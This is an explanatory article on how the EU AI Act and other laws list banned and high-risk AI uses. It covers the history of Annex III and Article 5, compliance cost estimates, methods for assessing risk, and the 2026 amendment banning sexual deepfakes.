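# How lists of prohibited and high-risk AI uses are drawn and revised

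## What the lists are and what being listed means

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) list certain fields or practices, such as hiring, credit scoring or face recognition by the police, and attach a ban or extra duties to each. These domain lists sort AI by what people do with it, so two similarly built programs can face very different rules.

Software that ranks job applicants and software that recommends films can both learn from past choices, and both give the user an ordered set of suggestions. In the European Union (EU), applicant-ranking software is normally a high-risk system under the AI Act, the general AI law that entered into force in August 2024, because *Annex III* of the Act includes systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The annex has no entry for recommending films. *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*,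 an August 2024 press release from the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists recommender systems and spam filters among the systems that face no obligations.

The two programs differ in the harm that a bad ranking can do. A poor film suggestion wastes an evening, while a poor ranking of applicants can keep someone from getting a job, and the applicant may never learn why. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Commission, concluded that the risks of AI depend heavily on context and specific use, which is the basic case for regulating by use.

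The EU has the most elaborate list, but other governments have drawn up their own. Since April 2025, US federal agencies have had to follow extra rules for "high-impact AI", a category with a list of uses presumed to fall within it. Some US states, including Colorado in 2024, have passed laws built around "consequential decisions", meaning those that seriously affect a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit or care. Other rules cover only one sector or place. In 2019, for example, San Francisco barred its own departments from using facial recognition.

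### Banned, allowed with duties, or untouched

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. What each level means for a company depends on its role. The provider develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. For hiring software, the provider is usually the software company and the deployer is usually the employer.

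Prohibited practices, such as social scoring, are at the top. Providers may not sell or supply systems for these practices, and deployers may not use them, apart from stated exceptions. Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fine for breaking these bans at EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaking most of the high-risk duties, the maximum is EUR 15 million or 3%.

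A ban can still apply a different test to each role. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these bans if the system exists to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to make such material. Someone who edits landscape photographs with a badly protected image generator therefore does not break the bans, though the company that supplied the generator may have.

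High-risk systems are lawful, but they come with work attached, and most of it falls on the provider. Before sale, the provider must:

- manage the system's risks and check the quality of its data;
- write technical documentation and instructions for use;
- build in record-keeping and a way for people to oversee the system;
- test its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for doing all of this consistently;
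- complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the requirements.

Deployers have lighter duties than providers. An employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the software, monitor its performance, keep its logs, and tell workers about it. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the software. The software may still be high-risk if a human recruiter makes the final decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, points out that a tool may be high-risk wherever it materially influences an employment decision.

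The next level down carries transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image or text generators must mark their systems' output. Official guidance is inconsistent on whether recommenders belong at this level. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide by the German regulator, lists recommendation algorithms among the systems with transparency duties, but also counts personalised product suggestions among applications with few rules or none. The Commission's view that recommenders face no obligations fits the law better. Article 50 of the Act, which contains these duties, covers chatbots, synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, but does not mention recommenders.

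Everything else is untouched, at least by these parts of the AI Act. The film service must still obey data protection and consumer law.

### How the EU Act is built

The bans are in Article 5, which had eight when the Act passed, including bans on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and on untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The Commission now counts nine because it treats the two bans added in 2026 as one.

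The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. One is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws on goods such as medical devices, toys and radio equipment. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I, where the AI requirements will apply to manufacturers through the machinery law itself.

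The other route runs through Annex III, which names eight areas:

1. biometrics;
2. critical infrastructure;
3. education and vocational training;
4. employment and the management of workers;
5. essential private and public services;
6. law enforcement;
7. migration, asylum and border control;
8. justice and democratic processes.

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it matches one of the 25 or so specific use cases listed under them. For example, the list includes software that allocates tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personality, but not software that allocates tasks by order of arrival. Article 6(3) also exempts some matching systems that do little to influence a decision.

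The same technology can appear at more than one level. Emotion recognition is prohibited in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and is high-risk elsewhere. Listing a use in Annex III does not permit it. The areas of biometrics, law enforcement and migration cover systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other law.

Classification depends mostly on a system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers therefore have some control over how their systems are classified, though the draft guidelines would limit that control. If a provider presents a general chatbot as suitable for almost any use, without consistently excluding high-risk ones, the European Commission would treat those high-risk uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. A line in the terms of service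 that rules out hiring would not help a company whose advertising shows the chatbot sorting CVs. The guidelines will not be legally binding even in final form, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

Deployers can also become providers. Article 25 gives a provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer would take on these duties if it set up a chatbot to score applicants when the chatbot's maker had clearly restricted it to other work. Article 25 normally obliges the original maker to help with documents and technical access, unless the maker clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The employer could therefore be responsible for documentation that it has no right to obtain under that article.

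The Act's first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the new ones since 2 December 2026. Duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in Annex I products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. In the recitals to the amendment, the European Union blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

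A provider that follows the standards can presume that it complies. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, with updates to October 2026), the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

Listing will also have less effect on older products. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model has gone on sale, so a provider that sells hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to new customers after the duties begin. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

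### Why lawmakers use lists

Instead of listing uses, lawmakers could require everyone who builds or uses AI to take reasonable care wherever a system might seriously harm people, and leave regulators and courts to decide which systems those are. Legal theorists call such a requirement a standard. A requirement whose content is fixed in advance, like an entry in Annex III, is a rule. The two differ mainly in when somebody decides what the law requires. The legislature settles a rule's content once, before any case comes up, and everyone can read it, while officials and judges settle much of a standard's content later, as they look at the facts of each case.

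Timing matters under the AI Act because a provider has to choose its data, keep its records and design human oversight while it is still building the system. A court's finding years later that the system was high-risk is of little use to it. A standard would also leave each provider to estimate the risk of its own system, which the Bundesnetzagentur explains as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Two honest companies could estimate different risks for the same product, and a company that would save money with a lower estimate has a reason to arrive at one.

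The drawback of a rule is that it fits some cases badly. It is over-inclusive when it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones, and Annex III appears to be both. Its education entry covers systems that "evaluate learning outcomes", which on its face includes software that marks practice tests that don't count toward a grade. Its insurance entry covers only life and health insurance, so it leaves out AI that prices car insurance, even though a premium mistakenly set too high could keep someone from driving to work.

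Recommendation engines are a harder case than the film service suggests. Renda and colleagues warned that these engines, combined with misinformation campaigns, could lead to addiction and the manipulation of opinion. Annex III covers systems intended to influence how people vote, but a news feed designed only to hold attention doesn't have that purpose, whatever its effect on readers.

No definition of "high-risk" has satisfied everyone. When the Commission consulted on its plans in 2020, it received 408 position papers, and Renda and colleagues counted at least 74 that called its definition unclear or in need of improvement. Some respondents thought it too broad and others too narrow. Many also thought that two risk categories, high and low, were too few.

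Regulators can also score each system. Renda and colleagues describe Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sorts government systems by level of impact, and a proposal from Germany's Data Ethics Commission for a five-level scale of potential harm, the same for every sector, with a full or partial ban at the top. Such scales can fit individual systems better than a list does, but someone has to score every system honestly. A list works best where many similar products carry similar risks, as with hiring software, and less well where one product has many uses. For general-purpose AI models, lawmakers have turned to other triggers, such as the amount of computation used in training.

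### What listing was expected to cost

The best-known figures come from the same 2021 study, which Renda and colleagues finished before the Act had a final text, so they are forecasts rather than a record of what companies have paid. The researchers assumed an AI system that costs EUR 170,000 to develop. They broke each planned requirement into tasks, estimated the hours with cost tables from the German statistical office, and checked the results with experts and industry.

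| Item | Estimate (EUR) | Share of development cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the five planned requirements | 29,277 | 17% |
| The same, less work firms would do anyway and savings from experience | about 18,700 | 11% |
| Certification by an outside body | 16,800–23,000 | 10–14% |
| Setting up a new quality management system | 193,000–330,000 | 114–194% |
| Running that system for a year | 71,400 | 42% |

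Robustness and accuracy was the most expensive of the five requirements, at EUR 10,733, and training data was the cheapest, at EUR 2,763. The quality management system costs far more than any of these and could cost more than the product itself. A company with many AI products can spread that expense across them, and a company that already has such a system avoids most of it. The burden would be heaviest for a small firm releasing its first listed product. Renda and colleagues thought the initial expense might deter newcomers from high-risk AI, but they expected only a moderate effect on the survival of small firms if the duties applied only to high-risk systems.

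The total cost of compliance depends on how long the high-risk list is. For 2025, the study projected costs of EUR 1.6 billion to 3.3 billion across the global AI industry, assuming that 10% of systems would count as high-risk. At 20%, the same method would give roughly double. The study described its estimates as tentative. They leave out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, as well as the value of any harm that the duties might prevent. The study also noted that qualified certifiers were in very short supply.

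Some of their assumptions no longer match the law. Among Annex III systems, only those in biometrics may need an outside assessor, and providers of the others check their own compliance. A company that makes hiring software therefore doesn't need to budget for certification. It still needs a quality management system, but the 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified one. The original Act allowed this only for the very smallest companies.

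## Choosing the uses that count as high-risk

Annex III grew out of a two-part test that the European Commission proposed in a White Paper of February 2020. An AI application would count as high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and in a way that made those risks likely. AI that schedules hospital appointments would meet the first condition but not the second, since a scheduling error rarely does serious harm.

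The law would have listed the sectors exhaustively. The Commission suggested judging the use by its effect on people: legal or similarly significant effects; injury, death or serious damage; and effects that a person couldn't reasonably avoid.

The test's list of risky sectors would have missed most hiring software, because employers hire in every sector. The Commission therefore proposed to treat recruitment, and other uses that affect workers' rights, as high-risk in every sector. It did the same for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by checking their faces or other features against a database.

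### Why the sector test failed

The European Commission consulted the public on the White Paper between February and June 2020 and summarised the replies in its *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the draft Act. Only 449 of the 1,215 participants answered the question about the definition of high-risk, and 59% of those supported the definition. At least 19 position papers called the two-step test inadequate. Some businesses objected to judging risk by sector and wanted regulators to look at the context of each use, though two of the three small companies that discussed the test liked the sector approach. The German think tank cep complained in its brief, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that the Commission had not made clear when a risk counted as "significant".

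Participants could also name uses they considered high-risk. Autonomous weapons and defence came up most often, with at least 41 mentions, followed by remote biometric identification with 34, critical infrastructure with 28, employment with 21 and predictive policing with 18. The Commission left purely military AI outside the law, so the most common answer could not be included in the annex.

In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted its own proposal, which still combined risky sectors with risky uses. The Commission dropped the sector condition the following spring. It reasoned that an application in a risky sector can be harmless, such as document management in a court, and that an application in an unlisted sector can be dangerous. It also rejected a law with only general criteria, because companies would not know whether the rules applied to them.

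Sectors survived in a weaker role, as the eight areas of Annex III, which limit what the Commission can add later without new legislation.

### From a pool of candidates to nine rows

The largest countable source of candidates for the Commission's 2021 draft was a draft technical report from the international standards body ISO, with 132 examples of AI applications. The Commission added the uses that Parliament had called high-risk, suggestions from the public consultation, court cases, academic literature, and the results of a trial of its expert group's ethics guidelines, in which more than 350 organisations took part. It did not give the total number of candidates, so nobody can work out what share of them it listed as high-risk.

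The Commission then screened the pool with ten criteria. They covered how widely people used a system, what harm it had done or might do, how many people it could affect, whether those people could opt out, how vulnerable they were, and whether anyone could undo the result. They also covered whether the law already offered remedies or protection. Nine rows survived:

- remote biometric identification in public places;
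- dispatching emergency services;
- safety components of essential infrastructure;
- access to education and the assessment of students;
- recruitment and the management of workers;
- creditworthiness and credit scores;
- eligibility for social security;
- predictive policing and "certain other" systems in law enforcement, asylum, migration and border control;
- assistance with judicial decisions.

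For each row, the Commission noted the possible harms, the criteria that mattered most, and its evidence. Some of that evidence was strong. The social security row cites a Dutch court decision on a welfare-fraud system called SyRI and a report on a Swedish program that had stopped payments to up to 70,000 unemployed people. The evidence for emergency dispatch was thinner, consisting of a report from the EU's fundamental rights agency and an ISO example about simulating earthquakes. Seven of the nine rows mention some indication of actual harm. The other two, emergency dispatch and infrastructure, were included because of how severe a failure could be.

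The Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. It gave one explanation for all the candidates it rejected, which was that they either caused no relevant harm or had a probability or severity of harm below "high". It published no scores or cut-off. An outsider can see why credit scoring is on the list, but can't check whether the Commission judged the rejected uses in the same way.

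It did explain most of its disagreements with Parliament. It left out algorithmic trading because a financial regulation already covered it, and political campaigns because it expected two other proposed laws to deal with them. For brokering, taxation and emission controls, it thought existing law was sufficient and evidence of harm was lacking, though it left room to add them later.

The draft Act turned the nine rows into 21 entries in its annex. Eleven of these came from the row on policing and migration, which named only predictive policing and referred to the rest as "certain other AI systems". The eleven included lie detectors, the detection of deepfakes by police, and the checking of travel documents.

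### What the Council and Parliament changed

Both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then rewrote the annex. The Council's version of December 2022 added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance, and removed three of the policing and border entries, as the law firm Allen & Overy describes in *The Council of the EU adopts an approach on the proposed AI Regulation*.

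PYMNTS (2022), a payments news site, reported that insurance was the "heated topic". A late change limited the entry to risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance and left other insurance to its own sector's laws, which is why Annex III does not list car insurance today. According to the Council of the EU (2022), the member states' ambassadors approved the final compromise unanimously on 18 November, so the vote does not show which governments had wanted a longer or shorter entry.

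The Parliament voted 499 to 28 in June 2023, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Its amendments covered the whole draft law, so the vote does not measure support for any one entry. In an opinion published by the European Parliament (2022), the member drafting the culture committee's position had already pressed for more uses in education, media and culture to be listed as high-risk.

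The table compares the Commission's draft with the final Act and gives the main changes that the two institutions wanted in between.

| Use | Draft of 2021 | Changes sought, 2022–2023 | Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition and sorting people by biometric traits | Emotion recognition only for police and border authorities | Parliament added a general entry | Listed |
| Critical digital infrastructure | Not listed | Council and Parliament added it | Listed |
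| Deciding what level of education suits a person; detecting cheating in exams | Not listed | Parliament added both | Both listed |
| Allocating tasks to workers | All such systems | Parliament narrowed it to allocation by behaviour or personal traits | Narrowed |
| Credit scoring | Listed, except small providers' tools for their own use | Parliament replaced that exception with one for fraud detection | Listed, except fraud detection |
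| Life and health insurance | Not listed | Council and Parliament added it | Listed |
| Public benefits and services | Listed in general terms | Parliament named healthcare, housing, energy and internet | Healthcare named, the others not |
| Sorting emergency calls and patients | Only the dispatch of emergency services | Parliament added both | Both listed |
| Predicting who will offend | Listed | Parliament removed it, wanting a ban | Partly banned, otherwise listed |
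| Police detection of deepfakes | Listed | Council and Parliament removed it | Not listed |
| Searching large data sets for crime patterns | Listed | Council removed it, Parliament kept it | Not listed |
| Checking travel documents | Listed | Council removed it, Parliament kept it | Not listed |
| Identifying people during border surveillance | Not listed | Parliament added it | Listed |
| Forecasting migration | Not listed | Parliament added it | Not listed |
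| Influencing elections or votes | Not listed | Parliament added it | Listed |
| Recommending posts on very large social media platforms | Not listed | Parliament added it | Not listed |

The European Parliament proposed nine new entries, and all but those on migration forecasts and social media recommenders were adopted in some form. When Parliament and the Council disagreed about removing a policing or border entry, the Council's position mostly prevailed.

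In 2021 the Commission justified the whole policing row, including crime analytics, by the severity of the consequences, the number of people affected and their inability to opt out. Those reasons applied to crime analytics just as well in 2024, when the entry was removed. Governments may have had good grounds for removing it, but those grounds are not among the ten criteria. Elections, by contrast, were added. The Commission had left them to other laws, which Parliament decided were not enough.

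The Council also wanted to exempt a listed system from high-risk status if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision, according to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. This exemption was a forerunner of the filter in Article 6(3). It made a longer list easier for governments to accept, because a new entry would no longer make every matching system high-risk.

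### Would tenant screening qualify?

Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission later add or modify use cases by delegated act, which requires no new legislative procedure. The use must fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk must be equal to or greater than that of systems already in Annex III. Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria for judging this risk, which the Commission also needs for its annual review of the list. Most come from the ten criteria of 2021. The new ones include the data that a system handles, its autonomy, and its benefits.

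Suppose a letting company uses a program to score rental applicants. The program predicts whether an applicant will damage the flat or fall out with the neighbours, and recommends whom to turn down. It does not estimate whether the applicant can pay; if it did, it might fall under the entry for creditworthiness. Annex III has no entry for private landlords' use of such a tool. Parliament's housing amendment would not have covered it either, because the amendment dealt with decisions by or on behalf of public authorities.

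The high-risk area closest to private renting is essential private and public services. Renting probably belongs there, because in 2021 the European Commission gave housing as an example of an essential service that people can be denied over a bad credit score.

The first of the eleven criteria is the intended purpose, which is easy to find in the provider's documents. The program helps decide who gets a home. The second is how widely people use such systems, or are likely to. The Commission could count landlords and applications, but Article 7 sets no threshold for how wide the use must be. The Commission applied this criterion loosely in 2021, when it listed AI for judges partly because of "increased possibilities" for its use.

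The Commission must also consider the nature and amount of the data, especially sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The program may hold none of this and still use postcodes that closely track ethnic origin, so the Commission would have to decide whether a stand-in counts as sensitive data. Another factor is how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. The letting agent can ignore any score, but an agent who has 200 applications and reads only the top ten has not reviewed the other 190.

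The fifth criterion is the record of past harm, which covers significant concerns about likely harm as well as proven cases. The Commission could cite complaints to regulators or other reports. It could probably cite foreign cases too, since in 2021 it used American ones to support the entries on hiring and courts. People may disagree about how much weight a foreign case deserves, because housing markets and tenancy laws differ. The sixth criterion is the potential extent of the harm, including its intensity and whether it affects many people or one group in particular. One wrongful refusal may add a week to an applicant's search, but if most landlords in a city buy the same program, the same mistake can cause repeated refusals.

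That also affects dependence on the outcome, the seventh criterion. A rejected applicant can go elsewhere in a city with plenty of empty flats, but may have nowhere to go in a tight market. The eighth criterion, an imbalance of power, points towards listing for most applicants, though a well-paid engineer is in a stronger position than a newly arrived refugee. The law doesn't specify whether to judge by the average applicant or the most vulnerable one.

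The ninth criterion is whether anyone can easily correct or reverse the outcome. Under the law, outcomes with an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible, which removes much of the judgement. The remaining dispute is whether losing a flat has such an effect.

The tenth criterion, the benefits of the use, counts against listing. Better predictions might reduce damage and make landlords more willing to accept tenants without references, but the Commission would have to decide how to compare a landlord's savings with a tenant's lost home. The last criterion is how well existing EU law prevents harm and what remedies it offers, apart from claims for damages. EU law already prohibits racial discrimination in housing, but a rejected applicant who never sees the score will struggle to use that protection. For credit scoring, the Commission expected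 anti-discrimination law to miss many cases of indirect discrimination.

Most of these answers favour adding tenant screening, but Article 7 gives the criteria no weights. Nor does it specify which of the 25 or so existing uses a new one should be compared with. Tenant screening looks at least as risky as software that marks practice tests, and less risky than software that helps the police assess suspects. Credit scoring seems the fairest comparison. The Commission considered it high-risk partly because it can keep people out of housing, and it would be odd to rank a program that does so directly any lower. A letting company could answer that a credit score also affects loans and phone contracts, but the comparison still makes a good case for listing tenant screening.

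### What "risk" means in the Act

Comparing tenants with suspects is difficult because of how the Act defines risk. Article 3(2) defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method for calculating it in documents from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. They also show that each part of the definition has several reasonable readings, which can put the same system in different risk classes.

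Probability depends on which event one counts. Suppose the tenant program wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000 and handles 10,000 applications a year. Its provider can honestly report either a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting any one application or a greater than 99.99% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one during the year.

When data is missing, the estimated probability of a harm depends on the analyst's method. If a harm has never appeared in the data, an analyst who relies only on observed frequencies would put its probability at zero, while one who starts from a prior estimate would put it above zero. Analysts can also use the top or the bottom of the plausible range, depending on whether they would rather regulate too much or too little.

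Severity is hard to measure because a loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, people value the same loss differently, and the effects of one decision can spread widely. Money works as a common unit for measuring damage to property, but much less well for measuring harm to free expression or the rule of law.

The usual way to combine the two parts is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results:

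Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a harmful event, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. The formula can rank uses in a way few people would accept. Suppose a poor film suggestion has a severity of 1 and a probability of 20%, and a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition has a severity of 90 and a probability of 0.1%. The expected risk is 0.2 for the film service and 0.09 for face recognition, so by this formula the film service is more than twice as risky.

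Gasiola and colleagues think a severity-first approach fits the Act better. The regulator would first exclude every use whose possible harm is not severe enough, then estimate probability only for the rest. With a severity cut-off of 50, the film service would be excluded at the first step. The researchers combine this approach with a balancing exercise, in which the regulator also considers the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what that regulation would cost.

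The structure of the Act gives good support to the view that the severity of possible harm matters more than its likelihood in choosing which uses to list. Outside its exceptions, the ban on live face recognition by police in public places applies without anyone having to show that harm is likely. The uses in Annex III all have potentially severe effects, and a provider can argue that its own system poses no significant risk only after the use has been listed. The 2021 selection also fits this view, since emergency dispatch and infrastructure were included because the possible harm was severe, even though none had been recorded.

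A severity-first reading describes the general order of the Act's reasoning better than it explains each choice. The filter in Article 6(3) depends largely on how much a system influences a decision, which is not quite the same as the probability of harm. The Commission also left out trading and political campaigns because of other laws, not because it thought the harm was mild.

### Who gets to do the calculation

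With no fixed method for assessing risk, companies can choose the one that suits them, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". If a harm that nobody has observed counts as having zero probability, a provider benefits from not looking for harm. For example, a company that sells tenant-screening software and never follows up on rejected applicants will have no harms to them on record.

Providers can't rewrite Annex III in this way, but they can choose a convenient calculation to argue that the filter exempts their own product. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers who claim this exemption to register their systems in the EU database. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that lawmakers kept the requirement but reduced the information providers must submit. Providers must also document their reasoning before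 the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. Registration makes risk hacking easier to find, but without an agreed method an authority may struggle to prove that a calculation is wrong. Gasiola and colleagues suggest asking for estimates under several readings of probability, which would at least show how much the result depends on the reading chosen.

They also accept that choosing a method is political. The history of the annex supports the same conclusion about the list as a whole. The Council and Parliament negotiated over the Commission's candidates rather than rescoring them, and the result depended on what governments would accept for their police and insurers as well as on the danger to the public. Elected politicians are entitled to decide that exam monitoring deserves more scrutiny than migration forecasts, but this means that a use missing from Annex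 III has not necessarily passed any safety test.

A published method might make later choices easier to check. In 2023 the European Parliament asked for an "objective and participative methodology" for rating risk, and Article 112 of the final Act requires the Commission's AI Office to develop one.

Some legal scholars, including Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, doubt that this can work for fundamental rights. They see rights as moral boundaries, and think that anyone who uses a formula to trade a little privacy for a little efficiency misunderstands them. Similarly, the Commission said in 2021 that it could not put a monetary value on the effects on fundamental rights.

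Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts compare rights all the time. An EU court awarded EUR 400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. Judges also rank data protection against a business interest when they decide that it outweighs that interest in a particular case. Regulators could build a rough scale of severity from many such decisions without assigning a monetary value to anything.

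This answers part of the objection. A ranking needs no common unit, but it can't be multiplied by a probability, because it shows which harm is worse but not by how much. That is another reason to prefer the severity-first approach, which needs only an order and a cut-off. The Commission could rank a refused tenancy above a bad film suggestion and below a wrongful arrest, and most people would agree. It would still have to decide whether to put the cut-off above or below the tenancy, which court rulings on data transfers won't settle.

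## Deciding which AI practices the European Union bans

A second cut-off in the AI Act separates uses that are lawful with extra duties from uses that are banned. The Act lists eleven criteria for adding a high-risk use but none for adding a ban. Its recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, describe the banned practices only as particularly harmful, abusive and contrary to EU values such as human dignity, equality and democracy.

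The duties for high-risk systems better explain the difference between banned and high-risk uses. Better data, testing and human oversight can make a hiring program less likely to reject good applicants, so it makes sense to allow the program and require them. They do much less to fix social scoring, such as a city refusing someone a parking permit because of what they posted online, which would be just as unfair if the score were accurate. Most of the bans follow this reasoning, but not all. Police may use live face recognition in some cases, and a company can often avoid the two newest bans by adding safeguards.

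### From four bans to eight

The Commission's April 2021 draft proposed four bans. By 2024 the Council and Parliament had widened three of them, changed the exceptions to the fourth and added four more.

| Practice | Draft of 2021 | Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people | Subliminal techniques likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Also other manipulative or deceptive techniques, and any significant harm |
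| Exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Those due to age or disability | Also those due to a social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | By or for public authorities | By anyone |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned, with three revised exceptions |
| Predicting who will offend | High-risk | Banned if based only on profiling or personality traits |
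| Collecting facial images for recognition databases | No ban | Banned if untargeted and taken from the internet or CCTV |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | No ban | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | No ban | Banned, except for labelling lawfully acquired data sets and some police work |

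The Council extended the social scoring ban to private companies in its December 2022 position, and Parliament proposed the four new bans in its June 2023 position. Parliament also wanted to ban all live face recognition in public places, whoever used it, but governments insisted on exceptions for their police.

Under those exceptions, police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also respond to an imminent threat to life or a threat of terrorism, and look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the 2021 draft. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it first. In an emergency, police may start at once but must ask for approval within 24 hours. Searching recorded footage for a face is high-risk rather than banned.

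The ban on crime prediction is also narrower than it sounds. Police may not use software that labels someone a likely burglar because of their personality or neighbourhood, but they may use software to help assess a person whom objective facts already connect to a burglary.

### Emotion recognition on both sides of the line

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. A shop may use it on customers, as a high-risk system, if it tells them, but may not use it on its staff. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans, a call centre with a program that listens to both ends of a call may use it to detect anger in customers' voices but not in its employees'.

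The recitals give two reasons for banning emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. The science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and employees and pupils have little power to refuse. The first reason also applies to shops, where the ban does not, so only the second can explain why the ban is limited to work and education.

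Unequal power only partly explains why the Act bans emotion recognition at work. An asylum seeker facing a border official has no more power than an employee, and Parliament had wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and border authorities too, but the final Act left those uses in the high-risk category. When the Commission consulted the public in 2025, several respondents asked again for a ban in migration. The Commission answered in its first annual review of the lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), that there was no empirical evidence that the high-risk duties gave too little protection. Such evidence could hardly exist yet, because those duties do not start until December 2027.

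The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. It covers therapeutic uses, for example, but under the guidelines it does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. The Act does not count tiredness or pain as emotions, so a haulage company needs no exception to use a camera that detects drowsy drivers. Typed text is not biometric data, so this ban does not apply to an employer who scans staff messages for signs of anger, though data protection law and the high-risk entry on monitoring workers may still apply.

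### Two conditions for a new ban

Because the Act has no criteria for bans, the European Commission inferred some from its purpose. It will consider a new ban only if at least two conditions are both met:

- a new or emerging practice undermines EU values or the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, and no existing ban covers it;
- other EU law leaves a gap.

One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The harm could be severe, but the European Commission thought existing law dealt with it well enough. This view is reasonable because a 2013 EU directive already makes it a crime to sell programs designed mainly to attack computers.

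The outcome was different for sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or recordings of real people. The Commission considered whether the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities covered the systems that make them. It concluded that they did not, because such systems do not manipulate victims into harmful behaviour. For example, a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her may never have used the software.

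EU criminal law also left a gap. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who make and publish such images, but it is not aimed at companies that sell the tools. The second condition therefore depends on both what the other law forbids and whom it applies to. The Commission accepts that two laws can address the same practice in different ways and still leave part of the risk uncovered.

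Only Parliament and the Council can change Article 5, through the full legislative procedure. The Commission cannot change it by delegated act, so meeting both conditions does not create a ban. Parliament and the Council had already agreed to fill the gap by 20 May 2026, the date of the Commission's analysis of it.

### From the Grok images to a new law

In late December 2025, people began using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to undress women in photographs without their consent. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, puts the number of intimate images in the millions, and some showed minors. The Commission opened an investigation of X in January.

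Spain proposed a ban the same month, according to a Spanish government statement, *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (La Moncloa, 2026). A convenient way to pass it was to add it to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Council and Parliament were still working on. The Commission had proposed the package in November 2025 to delay deadlines and reduce paperwork, and its text contained no new bans. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* that France, Ireland and Slovenia were also in favour by early February, but noted that legal constraints might make it hard to add a ban to this package.

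Some governments had reservations about new bans, according to replies collected in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Finland opposed anything that could delay the package, including new bans. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 unless the amendment postponed them first, and companies needed to know well in advance whether it would. Belgium supported the aim but was waiting to hear from the Council's lawyers. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law, and Ireland wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

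Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps* reports that members of Parliament also disagreed over whether an explicit ban was needed. The Commission provided one argument for a ban when it told the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*.

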